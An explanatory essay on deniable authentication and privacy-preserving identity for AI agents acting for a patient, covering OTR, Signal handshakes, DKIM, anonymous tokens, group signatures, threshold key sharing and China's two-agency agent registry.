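A shared key and a MAC already let the clinic verify who sent a message without being able to prove it to anyone else. The off-the-record protocol of 2004 adds two protections: a stolen key reveals little about past conversations, and anyone can forge an old transcript.

To start, the agents run a Diffie–Hellman exchange. Ana's agent sends gˣ and the clinic's agent sends gʸ, where x and y are their secret numbers, and both compute gˣʸ. Each signs the public value it sends, so the other knows who sent it. These are the only signatures in the protocol. An outsider can tell from them that Ana's agent chose x, but not what it said afterwards.

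The agents derive an encryption key k = H(gˣʸ), where H is a hash function, and then a MAC key H(k). Anyone who can decrypt a message can therefore also rewrite it and calculate a matching tag. Each message carries a fresh public value for computing the next key, and both agents delete old secrets once they no longer need them, so a thief who breaks into the clinic's computer in June can't use its keys to decrypt traffic recorded in March. This property, called forward secrecy, doesn't help if the clinic saved the decrypted text.

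Once Ana's agent knows that the clinic has received every message that used a particular MAC key, it publishes that key, a step that Borisov and colleagues admitted looks surprising. The clinic loses nothing because it has already checked those messages, but from then on anybody can produce valid tags for them.

The choice of cipher makes forgery easier still. It combines the text m with a stream of key bits s by the exclusive-or operation, giving the ciphertext c = m ⊕ s. Someone who has guessed m can replace it with another text m′ of the same length by computing

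c ⊕ m ⊕ m′ = m′ ⊕ s,

which decrypts to m′. A stranger could turn Ana's "2,000 euros" into "3,000 euros" without learning the encryption key, and then use the published MAC key to give the new version a valid tag. A transcript that turns up later proves very little, since so many people could have written it.

### Signal's key agreement

Off-the-record messaging needs both sides to be online at the start, and its opening signatures show that each took part in some exchange. The messaging app Signal avoided both problems with a key agreement called X3DH. The wider Signal protocol also runs in WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger and serves billions of people, according to *Comprehensive Deniability Analysis of Signal Handshake Protocols* (Katsumata, Niot and colleagues, 2025).

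Suppose the clinic has a long-term secret c. It uploads gᶜ to a server, along with gᵖ, a "prekey" that lets others start a conversation while the clinic is offline. Ana's agent has a long-term secret a, and the clinic can look up the public value gᵃ. To start a conversation, the agent picks a fresh secret x, computes gᵃᵖ, gˣᶜ and gˣᵖ, and hashes them together into a shared key. (The hash normally also includes a fourth value, computed from a prekey that the clinic uses only once.) The clinic can compute the same values from its own secrets and the agent's public values.

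Calculating gᵃᵖ requires either a or p. The clinic holds p and knows it didn't start the conversation, so the holder of a must have. But Ana's agent has signed nothing, and the clinic could invent a conversation by picking x itself, looking up gᵃ, and calculating gᵃᵖ using p. It would then have a working key and could write both sides of the exchange, so a judge who sees only the transcript can't rule out that it did.

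The result changes if the judge takes part live. If the employer's lawyer generates p, gives the clinic only gᵖ, and handles the key calculation during the conversation, the clinic can't calculate gᵃᵖ. When a message passes the check, the lawyer therefore knows that it came from Ana's agent. The lawyer still can't prove this to anyone else, because the lawyer holds p and could have forged the message. As Shakib and colleagues note, researchers have extended the definition of deniability to cover a third party who interacts with the accuser during the session, but a protocol that satisfies the ordinary definition may not satisfy the extended one.

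### What deniability needs and what it costs

The clinic might not need a lawyer to take part. *Guaranteeing a Dishonest Party's Knowledge* (Fleischhacker and Rito, 2025) describes how a user could register a public key and then convincingly claim not to know the matching secret key. If the clinic could do this, it could show that it was unable to forge Ana's messages, so they would have to be genuine. Fleischhacker and Rito say that deniable authentication is therefore impossible with a standard public-key infrastructure, the usual system of certificates. Deniability requires a registration procedure which guarantees that anyone who registers successfully can recover a valid secret key from their own exchange with the authority. They call this procedure resource-intensive but not necessarily impractical, and show how to spread the work across its uses.

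That requirement is awkward for agents whose keys sit in protected hardware or a separate kernel. The better the clinic can show that it could not have used its key to forge a message, the less plausibly Ana can claim that it did.

Prekeys create a smaller problem. Once a Signal user's one-time prekeys run out, new contacts use a last-resort prekey, and the user's device keeps the matching secret until it uploads a new batch. Katsumata and his co-authors show that if someone seizes the device before then, an outsider can use the stored secret to prove that the device's owner took part. The user can still deny the conversation if the other participant makes the accusation. A clinic that hears from many new agents might often run out of one-time prekeys.

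A future judge might also have better tools for examining evidence collected today. Signal replaced X3DH with PQXDH in late 2023, mainly to stop people from recording messages now and decrypting them later with a quantum computer. Katsumata et al. studied a similar threat, which they call "harvest now, judge later", in which someone uses a quantum computer to examine an old transcript for signs of who took part. They proved that PQXDH remains deniable if the accuser followed the protocol, but for an accuser who cheated, they couldn't prove it without very strong assumptions. Fiedler and Janson (2024), in *A Deniability Analysis of Signal’s Initial Handshake PQXDH*, had earlier found PQXDH less deniable than X3DH because it adds a signature on one of the keys. They studied whether people can deny using the protocol at all, including uploading their keys, while Katsumata et al. studied whether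 people can deny a particular conversation. Ana cares mostly about the conversation, since many people use messaging software and her employer would learn little from knowing that she does too.

PQXDH still relies on Diffie–Hellman for authentication, so it isn't fully secure against quantum computers. No post-quantum method is yet efficient enough to take over that role. Using a standard post-quantum signature would bring back transferable proof, as both Shakib and colleagues and *Study of Post Quantum status of Widely Used Protocols* (2026) warn. Two-member ring signatures are one way to avoid this, and Katsumata et al. report signing 32 to 66 times faster and verification at least 146 times faster than in earlier implementations.

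In the 2026 protocol by Shakib and his co-authors, a handshake with one ring signature takes about 26 milliseconds and sends 3,813 bytes. That version relies partly on a key shared in advance, and anyone else who holds the key can impersonate the server. A second ring signature prevents this and brings the totals to 47 milliseconds and 5,101 bytes. Neither delay would matter much to an agent whose language model takes longer than that to write a sentence. Organising key registration and deciding who can be trusted with shared keys are harder problems.

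### Signatures against spam that became lasting proof

Email is the best evidence that unnecessary proof can do harm. Mail servers began signing messages to stop spammers from forging senders' addresses. Under the DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) standard, the sender's server signs the text and most of the headers of each outgoing email. The receiving server looks up the sender's public key in the internet's domain name system and checks the signature.

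This check matters for a few hours, or perhaps days, while the email is on its way. But the signature stays in the mailbox, and people archive old public keys, so anyone who gets hold of the email can verify it years later. *KeyForge* (Specter, Park and Green) reports that Jon Callas, one of the standard's original authors, has called this an unintended design flaw.

The problem grew worse when mail companies improved their security, as Matthew Green recounts on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2020). In 2012 the researcher Zachary Harris pointed out that Google and other companies were using keys so short that an attacker could crack them within hours on rented computers. He demonstrated this by forging emails from Google's founders. The companies switched to longer keys, which stopped such forgeries but also made each signature lasting evidence. Google used one key from 2012 to 2016,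 and an email from 2015 still passed the signature check in 2020.

Journalists and leakers soon began using the signatures to check stolen emails. When WikiLeaks published stolen emails from John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, it showed the DKIM result for each one. The Associated Press released a tool for making the same check. In some cases during that election, the signatures contradicted party officials who had disowned the emails, according to an earlier version of the KeyForge paper by Specter, Park and Green (2019).

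Specter and his co-authors accept that reporters might well have authenticated those emails without DKIM, for instance by comparing timestamps or asking other people involved. They object that DKIM automatically gives such proof to anyone who breaks into anyone's mailbox. A thief can sell, publish or threaten to publish private messages anonymously and still be believed. Some thieves have sold patients' medical data that they found in emails, so Ana's case is plausible. The remedy they propose, KeyForge, makes signatures forgeable after a delay. Some mail administrators already publish their old signing keys, with the help of a tool that diziet (2023) announced in *DKIM*.

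Lasting signatures have benefits too. Bloomberg News (2025) used cryptographic analysis, along with metadata and outside sources, to vet thousands of emails to and from the financier Jeffrey Epstein, and strongly authenticated some of them. A commenter on Green's post who claimed to have helped write DKIM called the lasting proof it leaves a "nice accident", useful when companies investigate employee misconduct. Another said there was no evidence that DKIM had increased email theft.

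Green's post gives no figures on theft, so the claim that signatures encourage it is plausible but unproven. Green's better reply is that mail customers never asked for every message to carry lasting proof, and that anyone who wants a provable email can sign it deliberately. This works for contracts but not for misconduct, since people rarely choose to sign evidence against themselves.

Agent designers could repeat the accident. *AI Identity* describes tokens that an agent can use only by signing the web address, type and time of each request, along with a single-use number. This signature guards against stolen tokens, and the service needs it for only a moment. If the service stores it, though, it has durable evidence that a particular key contacted a particular address at a particular time. That evidence might not include the text of Ana's question, but a web address containing the name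 of a treatment would be enough for her employer to work out what she was asking about.

### What an agent's traffic gives away

Flanagan's December 2026 post gives the main reason to think that agents increase the risk to privacy. People might use an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate, or to look for a new contract without their current clients finding out. Others might use one to manage a medical condition or work out whether they can afford to retire. Web tracking already reveals some of this, but a browsing history mostly shows which pages someone visited. An agent's instructions can also show what the person wanted, how much they could spend and which decisions they were willing to hand over.

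In one of Flanagan's examples, someone asks an agent for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. That request reveals far more than visits to several airline websites would. Ana's instructions could reveal as much if they named the treatment, the most she would pay and the days she could miss work without explaining why.

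Flanagan worries most about identifiers that let services combine these details. The clinic may know about the treatment, a lender about Ana's debts and a recruitment site about her job search. If her agent uses the same identifier with all three, anyone who obtains all three sets of records can link them. *AgentDID* (2026), a proposal for decentralised agent identities, acknowledges that its own repeated identity checks may exchange information about an agent's task and progress, which can reveal sensitive patterns of behaviour. The paper leaves this problem to future work.

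This is a strong argument for sharing less information and avoiding common identifiers, but it doesn't directly support deniability much. With a MAC, the clinic still learns who Ana is and what she asked, and it can sell that information. An advertiser doesn't need courtroom proof to show her an advert. Deniability helps only when the buyer or blackmailer would doubt an unsigned record.

Generative AI may make such doubts more common. In *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI*, Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin (2023) expect people to rely more on verification as convincing machine-made text spreads. They recommend deniable messages as one way to keep communication within its intended setting. If anyone can generate a believable chat between Ana and a clinic, an unsigned chat becomes weaker evidence, so someone who wants to expose her has more use for a signed one. But Jain and colleagues note that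 their proposal assumes the third party has no trust in the recipient. If Ana's employer already trusts the clinic, the clinic can expose her by telling the employer what she said.

### The 2014 debate and the rule about signing

Cryptographers have long disagreed about deniability. *Cryptographic Deniability* (Yadav, Gosain and Seamons, 2023) analysed a public mailing-list discussion from December 2014 in which 19 experts exchanged 81 messages over five days.

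Supporters of deniability said that it matches what people expect from private conversation, that users were used to it because older, unencrypted applications had never produced proof, and that journalists and whistleblowers needed it. In *Value of deniability*, dkg (2014) argued more modestly that courts had rarely tested the consequences of cryptographic signatures, which might harm people who thought they were using a secure system. dkg concluded that designers should avoid adding this new risk, even if deniability gave users no new protection.

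Opponents of deniability doubted that it offered much. Saitta (2014) asked whether any judge had ever accepted cryptographic deniability and called its legal value a fiction. Peter thought technical deniability a "geek fantasy", about as realistic as technical non-repudiation. Several experts pointed out that ordinary users can't easily forge messages in an app, so nobody is likely to believe someone who says the recipient forged one. When Appelbaum asked why people couldn't have both options, Saitta replied that a second option requires a lot of design work and user education, even if changing the protocol itself takes no work.

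Some of these objections are weaker for agents. A clinic's software can fabricate a long, believable conversation in seconds, so forging one no longer takes unusual skill. Agents can also choose between a MAC and a signature for each message without their principals having to learn the difference. Ana would still need to know her agent's default, however. Most of the US users Yadav and colleagues surveyed also said they wanted non-repudiation.

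The most serious objection to deniability is that some people need to prove what someone else wrote. The experts who opposed deniability mentioned business partners who rely on chats as evidence of a deal. Yadav and his co-authors add a criminal case from Romania, where a court was investigating WhatsApp messages in which a celebrity allegedly lured a woman into trafficking. No system can make the same message provable, as the woman needed, and deniable, as the suspect needed.

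Supporters of deniability propose signing only what third parties must be able to check. Hardman argues that the sender of a secret should decide whether others can share it with proof attached. Signing everything leaves a "digital exhaust" that can cause privacy problems years later. Shakib and colleagues describe setting up a deniable channel, then signing particular messages inside it when an application needs proof.

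The rule works well for business partners. A clinic that needs evidence can refuse to reserve a date until Ana's agent signs, and Ana can refuse to pay until the clinic does. The rule doesn't help the alleged victim in Romania, because nobody who sends threats or lures will agree to sign them. Supporters can reply that she has other evidence, and that courts in the United States and Switzerland regularly admit chats from deniable apps. But if courts accept unsigned chats against a suspect, they can accept them against Ana too, so deniability protects her less than its supporters would like.

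### Bargaining, payment and talks between companies

The argument is strongest for bargaining. Ana's agent may say that she can go up to 2,300 euros, or that she needs the treatment before a certain date. With proof of either statement, the clinic could show another seller how much she is willing to pay. Proof could also hurt the clinic, because Ana could use a signed discount to persuade other clinics or patients that its usual price is negotiable. Saitta quoted a participant in the 2014 discussion who had never needed deniability, but who gave negotiating with a potential employer as an example of a conversation where it might matter.

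Deniable bargaining carries a risk for Ana. Suppose the clinic's agent promises a free follow-up appointment and the clinic later refuses to provide it. She has a record of the promise, but no signature to prove it came from the clinic. Her agent can deal with this by asking the clinic to sign final terms that restate every promise she is relying on. Anything the agent forgets to include would be hard to prove, like a spoken assurance left out of a written contract.

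If the signed terms name Ana and the treatment, an employer who obtains them has the proof she was hoping to avoid, even without the earlier messages. Her agent could ask the clinic to sign terms that list only a date, a price and a reference number, with the medical details kept elsewhere. The rule about signing therefore has to cover what goes into a signed document as well as which messages to sign.

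The case for deniability fails for the payment. Ana wants proof at least as much as the clinic does, because without it the clinic could keep her 200 euros and claim that she never paid. Hardman wouldn't disagree, and neither would Borisov and colleagues, since they all accept signatures for debts and contracts. The signature only needs to cover the amount, the recipient, the date and the booking reference, so the haggling that led to the deposit can stay unsigned.

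Deniability is harder to justify when a manufacturer's agent negotiates with a supplier's agent, because no private person's conversation is at stake. The walk in the woods and Flanagan's concern about medical conditions and job searches lose most of their moral force here. The remaining argument is commercial secrecy, since neither company wants its rivals to see verified prices. Shakib and colleagues make a similar point about a utility that exchanges operational data with another organisation and has no reason to give it transferable proof of every session.

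However, companies answer to auditors, shareholders and regulators, who may need to reconstruct what an agent agreed to. If the two companies are competitors, deniable messages about prices could also help them run a cartel. Each company could keep a full internal log while giving the other side only MACs. This would protect its prices from rivals and give its own auditors something to examine, although a company's log of its own activity is weak evidence.

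## Ways to keep the person unknown and the agent answerable

A MAC keeps the clinic from proving what Ana's agent said, but the clinic still knows that the agent works for Ana. The two clinics she turns down don't need to know that. Some designs withhold her name from all three and give them something else to rely on, such as a cap on how many requests an agent can send or a procedure that lets a court find out whose agent it was.

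He and colleagues describe this as separating association from disclosure. A system can tie an agent to a verified person without revealing that person to the businesses the agent deals with. They trace the idea to the cryptographer David Chaum, who argued in 1985 that transaction systems could prevent abuse without identifying everyone who used them. Later designs differ mainly in whether anyone can undo the anonymity and how many parties must cooperate to do it.

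### Naming the provider instead of the person

When a website doesn't know who is using an agent, it can identify the company that provides the agent instead. Web Bot Auth, a proposal that reached the IETF in 2025 with support from Cloudflare, which screens traffic for many websites, works this way. The provider publishes its public keys at a fixed address on its website. Its agent signs selected parts of each web request, such as the name of the site it is calling, along with the period for which the signature is valid. The site receiving the request fetches the key and checks the signature.

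If Ana's provider signs for all its customers with one key, the clinic learns which company sent the request and can complain to that company or block it. The clinic can't tell Ana from the other customers, though the provider can look her up in its own records. If the provider gave each customer a separate key, recipients could use the signatures to track each customer.

### Tokens that nobody can trace

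With Privacy Pass, Ana doesn't have to trust her provider to keep her identity secret. Once someone has checked that she is a genuine customer, an issuer gives her agent a token, which the agent later hands to the clinic. Even if the clinic shows the issuer the token, the issuer can't tell whose it was. Privacy Pass was designed to spare users of anonymity networks from repeatedly proving that they were human, and the IETF published it as a set of standards in 2024.

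One version uses a blind signature. The issuer has a public key (N, e) and a private number d. Raising a number to the power e and then to the power d, modulo N, gives the original number back. In simplified form:

1. The agent picks a random token t and computes its hash, h = H(t). It also picks a random number r and sends the issuer b = h · rᵉ mod N.
2. The issuer checks that Ana's account may have a token and returns bᵈ mod N, which equals hᵈ · r.
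3. The agent divides by r and keeps s = hᵈ mod N.
4. The agent gives t and s to the clinic, which checks that sᵉ mod N equals H(t) and that nobody has used t before.

This example uses N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, which are far too small for real use. If h = 5 and r = 2, the agent sends 5 · 8 = 40, which is 7 modulo 33. The issuer returns 7⁷, which is 28, and the agent halves it to get s = 14. The clinic confirms that 14³ is 5 modulo 33. The issuer has seen 7 and 28, while the clinic has seen 5 and 14. For any other usable token, some value of r would also have produced the issuer's 7, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't help the issuer work out which token was Ana's.

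The clinic keeps a list of used tokens so that the agent can't use one twice. A token can also include a challenge from the clinic, so that it works only there. The issuer decides how many tokens each account gets, for example ten per day.

Fetching a token for every request is cumbersome for an agent that makes thousands. In October 2025, Cloudflare's engineers described two alternatives for agents, Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials and Anonymous Credit Tokens. With a rate-limited credential, the issuer certifies a secret number u once, and the agent can then use it up to L times in a context c, such as "this clinic, today". In outline, the agent picks an unused number i below L for each request and computes a tag T = F(u, c, i), where F is a function whose outputs look random to anyone who doesn't know u. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the clinic check that the tag is correct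 without learning u. If L is 3, the first three tags look unrelated, but a fourth request has to repeat one of them, and the clinic refuses it. A credit token works more like a prepaid card. The agent spends part of a hidden balance and receives a new token for the rest.

Some electronic cash schemes from the late 1980s went further and exposed anyone who spent the same coin twice. In a simplified version, the owner's identity is a number a. The shop sends a challenge R, and the owner replies with y = a + w·R mod p, where w is a secret number fixed in the coin. One payment reveals one point on this line, which is consistent with every possible a. Spending the coin again reveals a second point, and two points determine the line and therefore the identity.

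Tokens limit the number of bookings a stranger can make, but a clinic left with ten empty appointments still can't bill anyone. Even under a court order, nobody can identify whose tokens were used unless the clinic or the issuer kept other evidence, such as network addresses. The limit also depends on how good the issuer's checks are, since a fraudster might open a thousand accounts or buy other people's tokens. Ana stays anonymous only if many other people hold tokens from the same issuer. If the issuer gave her a public key that nobody else had, each of her tokens would identify her, so users need a way to confirm that they all have the same key.

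Misconduct can also have consequences without anyone learning the person's name. Microsoft Research's *Rethinking trust in direct messages in the AI era* outlines a system in which the sender attaches a cryptographic tag to a message. The recipient sees the sender's reputation and can use the tag to file a complaint that lowers it. A clinic could report ten missed appointments this way. The post leaves open who should run the system and how to stop people from opening new accounts once their reputation is ruined. A clinic could also file false complaints about a good customer.

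### Proving a fact without showing the credential

A token shows little more than an issuer's approval of its holder. An anonymous credential can also carry facts, such as Ana's age and country of residence. The issuer signs a list of these facts. Ana's agent then gives the clinic a zero-knowledge proof that it has a valid signature on a list that meets the clinic's condition, for example that the patient is over 18. The clinic never sees the signature, so it can't match two uses of the same credential.

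Many systems, such as the European Digital Identity Wallet, let users choose which facts to reveal but still show the issuer's signature. EU law forbids issuers to track how people use their credentials without permission, but He and colleagues point out that the wallet's current formats show the same signature each time someone presents a given credential. If a clinic passes that signature to the issuer, the issuer can work out which patient made the enquiry. He and colleagues have a competing system, but the technical point doesn't depend on that.

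Proposals for agents face the same difficulty. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) combines signed credentials with decentralised identifiers, which their holders control with a key, and suggests using zero-knowledge proofs to prove facts without revealing the underlying data. But it also proposes that an agent's identity describe its origin, purpose, capabilities, behaviour and relationships. A profile that detailed could single out Ana's agent even without her name. *AWiki*, a slide presentation by Chang (2026), describes agents whose users control their own identities and encrypt their messages end to end. It also promotes a single identifier that works across the network, so all three clinics would see the same identifier even though Ana controlled it.

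### A different pseudonym for each service

A pseudonym that changes from clinic to clinic solves this problem. Suppose an issuer has certified a secret number u for Ana, and H turns a clinic's name c into an element of a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly recover u from H(c)ᵘ. Her agent's pseudonym at that clinic is

P = H(c)ᵘ,

and a zero-knowledge proof shows that u is a certified secret. The clinic sees the same P every time and can recognise a returning customer. Another clinic sees a different value and, under standard assumptions, can't tell that both came from the same secret.

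The issuer can certify only one secret per person, which makes bans effective. If Ana misses ten appointments, the clinic can block her pseudonym, and she can't return under a new one, as she could if her agent just generated new keys. But the clinic can't warn other clinics about her.

Ana can still choose to identify herself. If the clinic denies that it offered a discount, her agent can prove to a court that the pseudonym in the clinic's signed offer belongs to her. Nobody else can prove this if only her agent knows u. In some systems, a central authority assigns the pseudonyms instead, and it can look her up if it keeps the list.

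Pseudonyms don't disguise what the agent writes. Three enquiries about the same unusual treatment for the same two weeks in March, sent within a minute of one another, probably came from one patient, even if each uses a different pseudonym.

### Group signatures and the power to open them

Group signatures let someone find Ana without her cooperation. Anybody can check that a member of the group signed a message, but only an opener can find out which member it was. Arrangements in which one or more parties hold such a power are known as identity escrow. (The ring signatures that can make a message deniable have no opener.) A group signature scheme has six parts:

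- **Setup** creates a group public key gpk, an issuing key ik and an opening key ok.
- **Join** makes Ana's agent a member. The agent picks a secret x, computes a public value X from it, and sends X to the issuer, signed with a key that others already know to be Ana's. The issuer returns a certificate for x without learning x, and enters Ana's name and X in a register.
- **Sign** encrypts X for the opener, giving a ciphertext C, and produces a zero-knowledge proof π that the signer knows a certified x and that C contains the matching X. The proof also covers the message m. The signature σ consists of C and π.
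- **Verify** checks π using gpk and m, which anyone can do.
- **Open** uses ok to decrypt C, finds X in the register, and returns Ana's name with a proof τ that the decryption was correct.
- **Judge** checks τ, so a court doesn't have to take the opener's word.

The last part makes non-frameability possible, meaning that nobody can make an innocent member appear to have signed. Formally, an attacker who holds both ik and ok should still have only a negligible chance of producing m, σ and τ such that

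Judge(gpk, Ana, m, σ, τ) = 1, although Ana's agent never signed m.

If a dishonest opener falsely names Ana, it can't produce a valid τ. A dishonest issuer could enter a made-up X beside her name, but it wouldn't have her signature on that X. The guarantee holds only if her agent alone has x, so it fails if her provider keeps a copy. It also doesn't stop a dishonest issuer from enrolling members who don't exist, whose signatures couldn't be traced to a real person.

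Group signatures protect Ana from false accusations better than from snooping. The opener can decrypt C for a harmless enquiry as easily as for a fraudulent deposit, and she would never know. Daza and co-authors, in 2022 work cited by He and colleagues, treat a manager with this power as a potential attacker and require the system to hold the manager accountable too.

### Requiring three of five to agree

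Designers can take this power away from a single opener by splitting the opening key. Suppose five institutions each hold a share and any three can open a signature. In Shamir's secret sharing, the key s is the starting value of a random curve

f(z) = s + az + bz² mod p,

where p is a prime, and institution i receives f(i). With p = 17, s = 11, a = 2 and b = 1, the five shares are 14, 2, 9, 1 and 12. Institutions 1, 3 and 5 can recover the key by multiplying their shares by 4, 3 and 11, numbers that depend only on which three take part:

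4·14 + 3·9 + 11·12 = 215, which is 11 modulo 17.

Two institutions learn nothing about the key from their shares, because for each of the 17 possible values of s, exactly one curve passes through their two points.

In practice the institutions shouldn't reassemble s, since anyone who saw it could open every signature. Instead, they can jointly decrypt a single ciphertext. In ElGamal encryption, C consists of gʳ and X·gʳˢ. Institution i computes (gʳ) to the power f(i) and publishes the result. Raising the three results to the powers 4, 3 and 11 and multiplying them gives gʳˢ. Dividing X·gʳˢ by this leaves X, which identifies the author of that message without opening any others. The institutions also need to generate the key jointly at the start, or whoever created it alone could keep a copy.

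A 3-of-5 arrangement protects Ana from two corrupt institutions and still works for the clinic if two are offline or refuse. Suppose each institution would give in to an improper request 10% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that three or more would give in to the same request is then less than 1%. If one minister appointed all five, they wouldn't decide independently, and that chance could be close to 10%.

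He and colleagues accept that threshold opening resists abuse better than their own system, but they object to it on practical grounds. The institutions would have to manage, replace and recover keys together at national scale, and a legitimate trace would fail if too few institutions were available. They add that the state would in practice appoint the institutions anyway. This is a fair prediction about China, but less obviously true of a country that could give key shares to a court, a data-protection authority and a patients' association.

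### China's two-agency system

The system that He and colleagues built splits knowledge between two government bodies and relies on ordinary cryptography. The Ministry of Public Security, which is in charge of the police, already runs a national online identity service. The State Information Center, a public institution under the country's economic planning agency, holds the register of agents and owns most of the joint venture that operates it. The first author's company helped develop the platform and owns shares in the venture. A third body, the national internet registry, gives each agent a readable address but holds nothing that connects the agent to a person.

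If Ana lived in China, she would bind her agent like this:

1. She opens the State Information Center's app, which sends her to the ministry's identity service. The service checks her face and identity.
2. The service sends the Center a confirmation and a reference number, but no name. The Center always gets the same number for Ana, and other organisations get different ones.
3. The Center gives Ana a digital identifier and records it beside the number. She has to do this only once, however many agents she uses.
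4. She installs the Center's connector, a piece of software, on her own device. Her agent creates a key pair, keeps the private key, and registers the public key with the Center.
5. The Center issues a signed credential that ties her identifier to the agent's public key. The credential contains neither her name nor the reference number.

The ministry can now use the reference number to identify Ana, and the Center can use it to identify her agent. Companies follow the same steps, except that a business registry checks their identity instead of the ministry.

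When Ana's agent pays the deposit, it uses the credential to generate a proof that the agent belongs to a verified person. The clinic checks and keeps the proof without seeing Ana's identifier or the reference number. Each service decides whether to ask for a proof, so the clinic could require one for deposits but not for enquiries.

If the deposit turns out to be fraudulent, a legal authority takes the clinic's record to the Center and compels it to hand over the agent's reference number. The authority then compels the ministry to say who the number belongs to. The Center doesn't learn Ana's name and the ministry doesn't learn which agent was involved, so only the legal authority can link Ana to the agent.

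This is better than a single database with an access policy. A hacker who breaks into the clinic finds no names in its proofs, and a corrupt official at either agency has only half of what they need to trace someone. An improper trace also requires two separate demands, which can leave a record at each agency.

### One state behind both agencies

He and his co-authors openly acknowledge the main weakness. The separation is "institutional rather than cryptographic", and Chinese authorities can lawfully compel both agencies. No technical control blocks an improper request from an official with authority over both, whereas a 3-of-5 key stops an official with only two shares from decrypting anything. They attribute the choice to the ministry's existing service, which already offered to confirm identities without revealing them. A threshold scheme would have required rebuilding that service.

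He and his colleagues also argue that involving two agencies makes a trace more visible than a purely cryptographic split might. It isn't clear who would see it. Each agency may log its own step, but nobody can combine the logs into a complete trace without holding both halves of the secret, which the design tries to prevent. The person traced is not notified either. An oversight body with the power to compare both logs could detect abuse, but he and his colleagues list such a body as a needed reform, not as part of the system.

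Ana's privacy has other gaps. The Center can see that all her agents share one reference number and can use it to build a profile of them. A new number for each agent would prevent this but make it harder to trace or block all of one person's agents. Services can compile profiles too, because an agent has the same public identifier everywhere. If all three clinics demanded proofs, they could compare records and see that one agent had contacted them all, though not that it was Ana's. She would also have to trust the connector, the software the Center supplies to handle her agent's credentials. The system is closed, so outsiders can't check how it behaves.

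The clinic also gives up the power to ban Ana, since she can register another agent, and the power to find out who cheated it without going through the authorities. He and his co-authors defend this by arguing that a clinic able to unmask a fraudster could unmask any other customer. But police are unlikely to compel two national agencies to cooperate over a missing 200 euros. If an authorised government agency asks, the Center can use the reference number to block all of a person's agents without learning who the person is. The paper doesn't say which agencies may ask or how a blocked person can appeal.

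### Plans for a launch

The authors scheduled the public launch for the third quarter of 2026. By early December, no launch announcement or operating data had come to light, though a government service can open without much publicity. The authors had promised to report how many agents people registered, what misuse the operators saw and how often authorities traced someone, as far as government secrecy rules allowed. They had also said they wouldn't treat zero traces as a success, since it could mean that the system deterred misuse, was too new or had hardly any users.

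Other Chinese schemes, easily confused with this one, did start in those months. In June the national standards authority released seven guidance documents on connecting agents, partly to address weak traceability and identity management, according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026). By late July agents in major industries had received more than 2,000 traceable identity codes under these standards, according to Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, runs a separate agent-identity network. It began a trial in Beijing and extended it to Xiamen on 18 September, according to Xiamen Daily's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026). In October it invited companies, universities and developers to apply for access, according to Securities Times' *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*. The reports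 describe registration, identity checks and address lookup but don't mention dividing the link between agent and principal among agencies, so these launches aren't evidence of whether He and colleagues' design works in practice.

China's Ministry of Public Security had tried something similar for people. South China Morning Post's *Blockchain-managed IDs arrive in China with new government-backed scheme* described RealDID, which would let internet users log in to websites without giving their phone numbers, while the government kept their identifying information.

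### Who learns what about Ana

The table assumes that each clinic demands whatever proof the design offers, and that nothing in the messages or network traffic identifies Ana.

| Design | What a clinic learns from an enquiry | Can the clinics match her three enquiries? | Who can trace the deposit to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth, one key per provider | Which provider runs the agent | No | The provider |
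| Rate-limited tokens | An issuer approved the sender | No | Nobody |
| A pseudonym for each service | Whether this customer has been in touch before | No | Nobody without her secret, or the authority that assigned the pseudonym |
| Group signature | A registered member sent it | No | The opener |
| Group signature with 3-of-5 opening | A registered member sent it | No | Any three of the five institutions |
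| China's two-agency system | The agent's public identifier, and that a verified person is behind it | Yes | A legal authority that compels both agencies |

The last column matters less for Ana than it seems to. If her agent pays by card, the bank knows who she is and the clinic may see her name. Even if she pays anonymously, the clinic will need to know who she is by the time she arrives for treatment. These designs help her most at the enquiry stage, when she is dealing with two clinics she will never visit.

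### Choosing among user, state and shared control

He and colleagues propose a test for choosing among three models: users hold their own credentials and decide what to reveal, the state holds the power to trace them (state escrow), or several parties each hold a share of that power. They adapt the test from constitutional law, where courts ask whether a measure serves a proper purpose, can achieve it, intrudes no more than necessary, and is worth the intrusion. For agent identity, they mainly ask whether businesses or the state threaten the principal more. They favour state escrow if the greater threat is businesses, because it hides names from all of them, and credentials held by users if it is the state. Serious legal consequences and the quality of the courts can also change the choice. Where judges can't restrain the tracing authority, their advice is "do not deploy escrow here".

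They decline to say whether China passes because, they say, this requires a legal analysis outside their expertise. That is a large omission from a paper about a system built for China, even if the operators' own verdict wouldn't have carried much weight.

The test also assumes that everyone in a country faces the same main threat, but a single national system has to serve people who face different ones. Ana fears her employer, and state escrow would protect her reasonably well. Another patient might want a treatment that the government restricts, and should fear the police more.

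It works better for individual actions. The paper argues for keeping some way to trace people because no major jurisdiction allows untraceable digital finance or contracts at scale. That reason applies to Ana's deposit but not to her enquiries. A clinic could accept anonymous tokens for enquiries and ask for a traceable signature only when an agent reserves a date.

User-held credentials may also be more practical than He and colleagues suggest. They object that users can choose to disclose nothing, which makes accountability voluntary. But a clinic can refuse to reserve a date for someone who discloses nothing, just as a hotel can refuse a guest who won't show a passport. He and colleagues also doubt that people can approve disclosures for an agent that makes thousands of decisions, but Ana could set rules in advance. Their objection about voluntary disclosure is stronger for fraud, because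 a fraudster won't help the police afterwards and the user-held model provides no other way to find them.

Authorities may introduce a power to trace people for serious crime and later use it for minor infractions, civil disputes or routine surveillance. Cryptography can't prevent this if the law changes. The paper recommends independent oversight, regular reviews with expiry dates, and published counts of traces. Registering an agent is voluntary under current Chinese law, according to the paper, but Ana would have little real choice if most services came to require proof of registration.

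Security researchers warned in reports published in 1997 and 2015 that compelled access creates an attractive target for attackers, adds dangerous complexity, and sets a precedent for other governments. He and his colleagues think the two-agency split answers the first objection and partly answers the second, but they accept that it does nothing about the third. Their answer to the first is only partly convincing, because an attacker who stole both databases could use the reference number that links them to match every registered agent to its owner.

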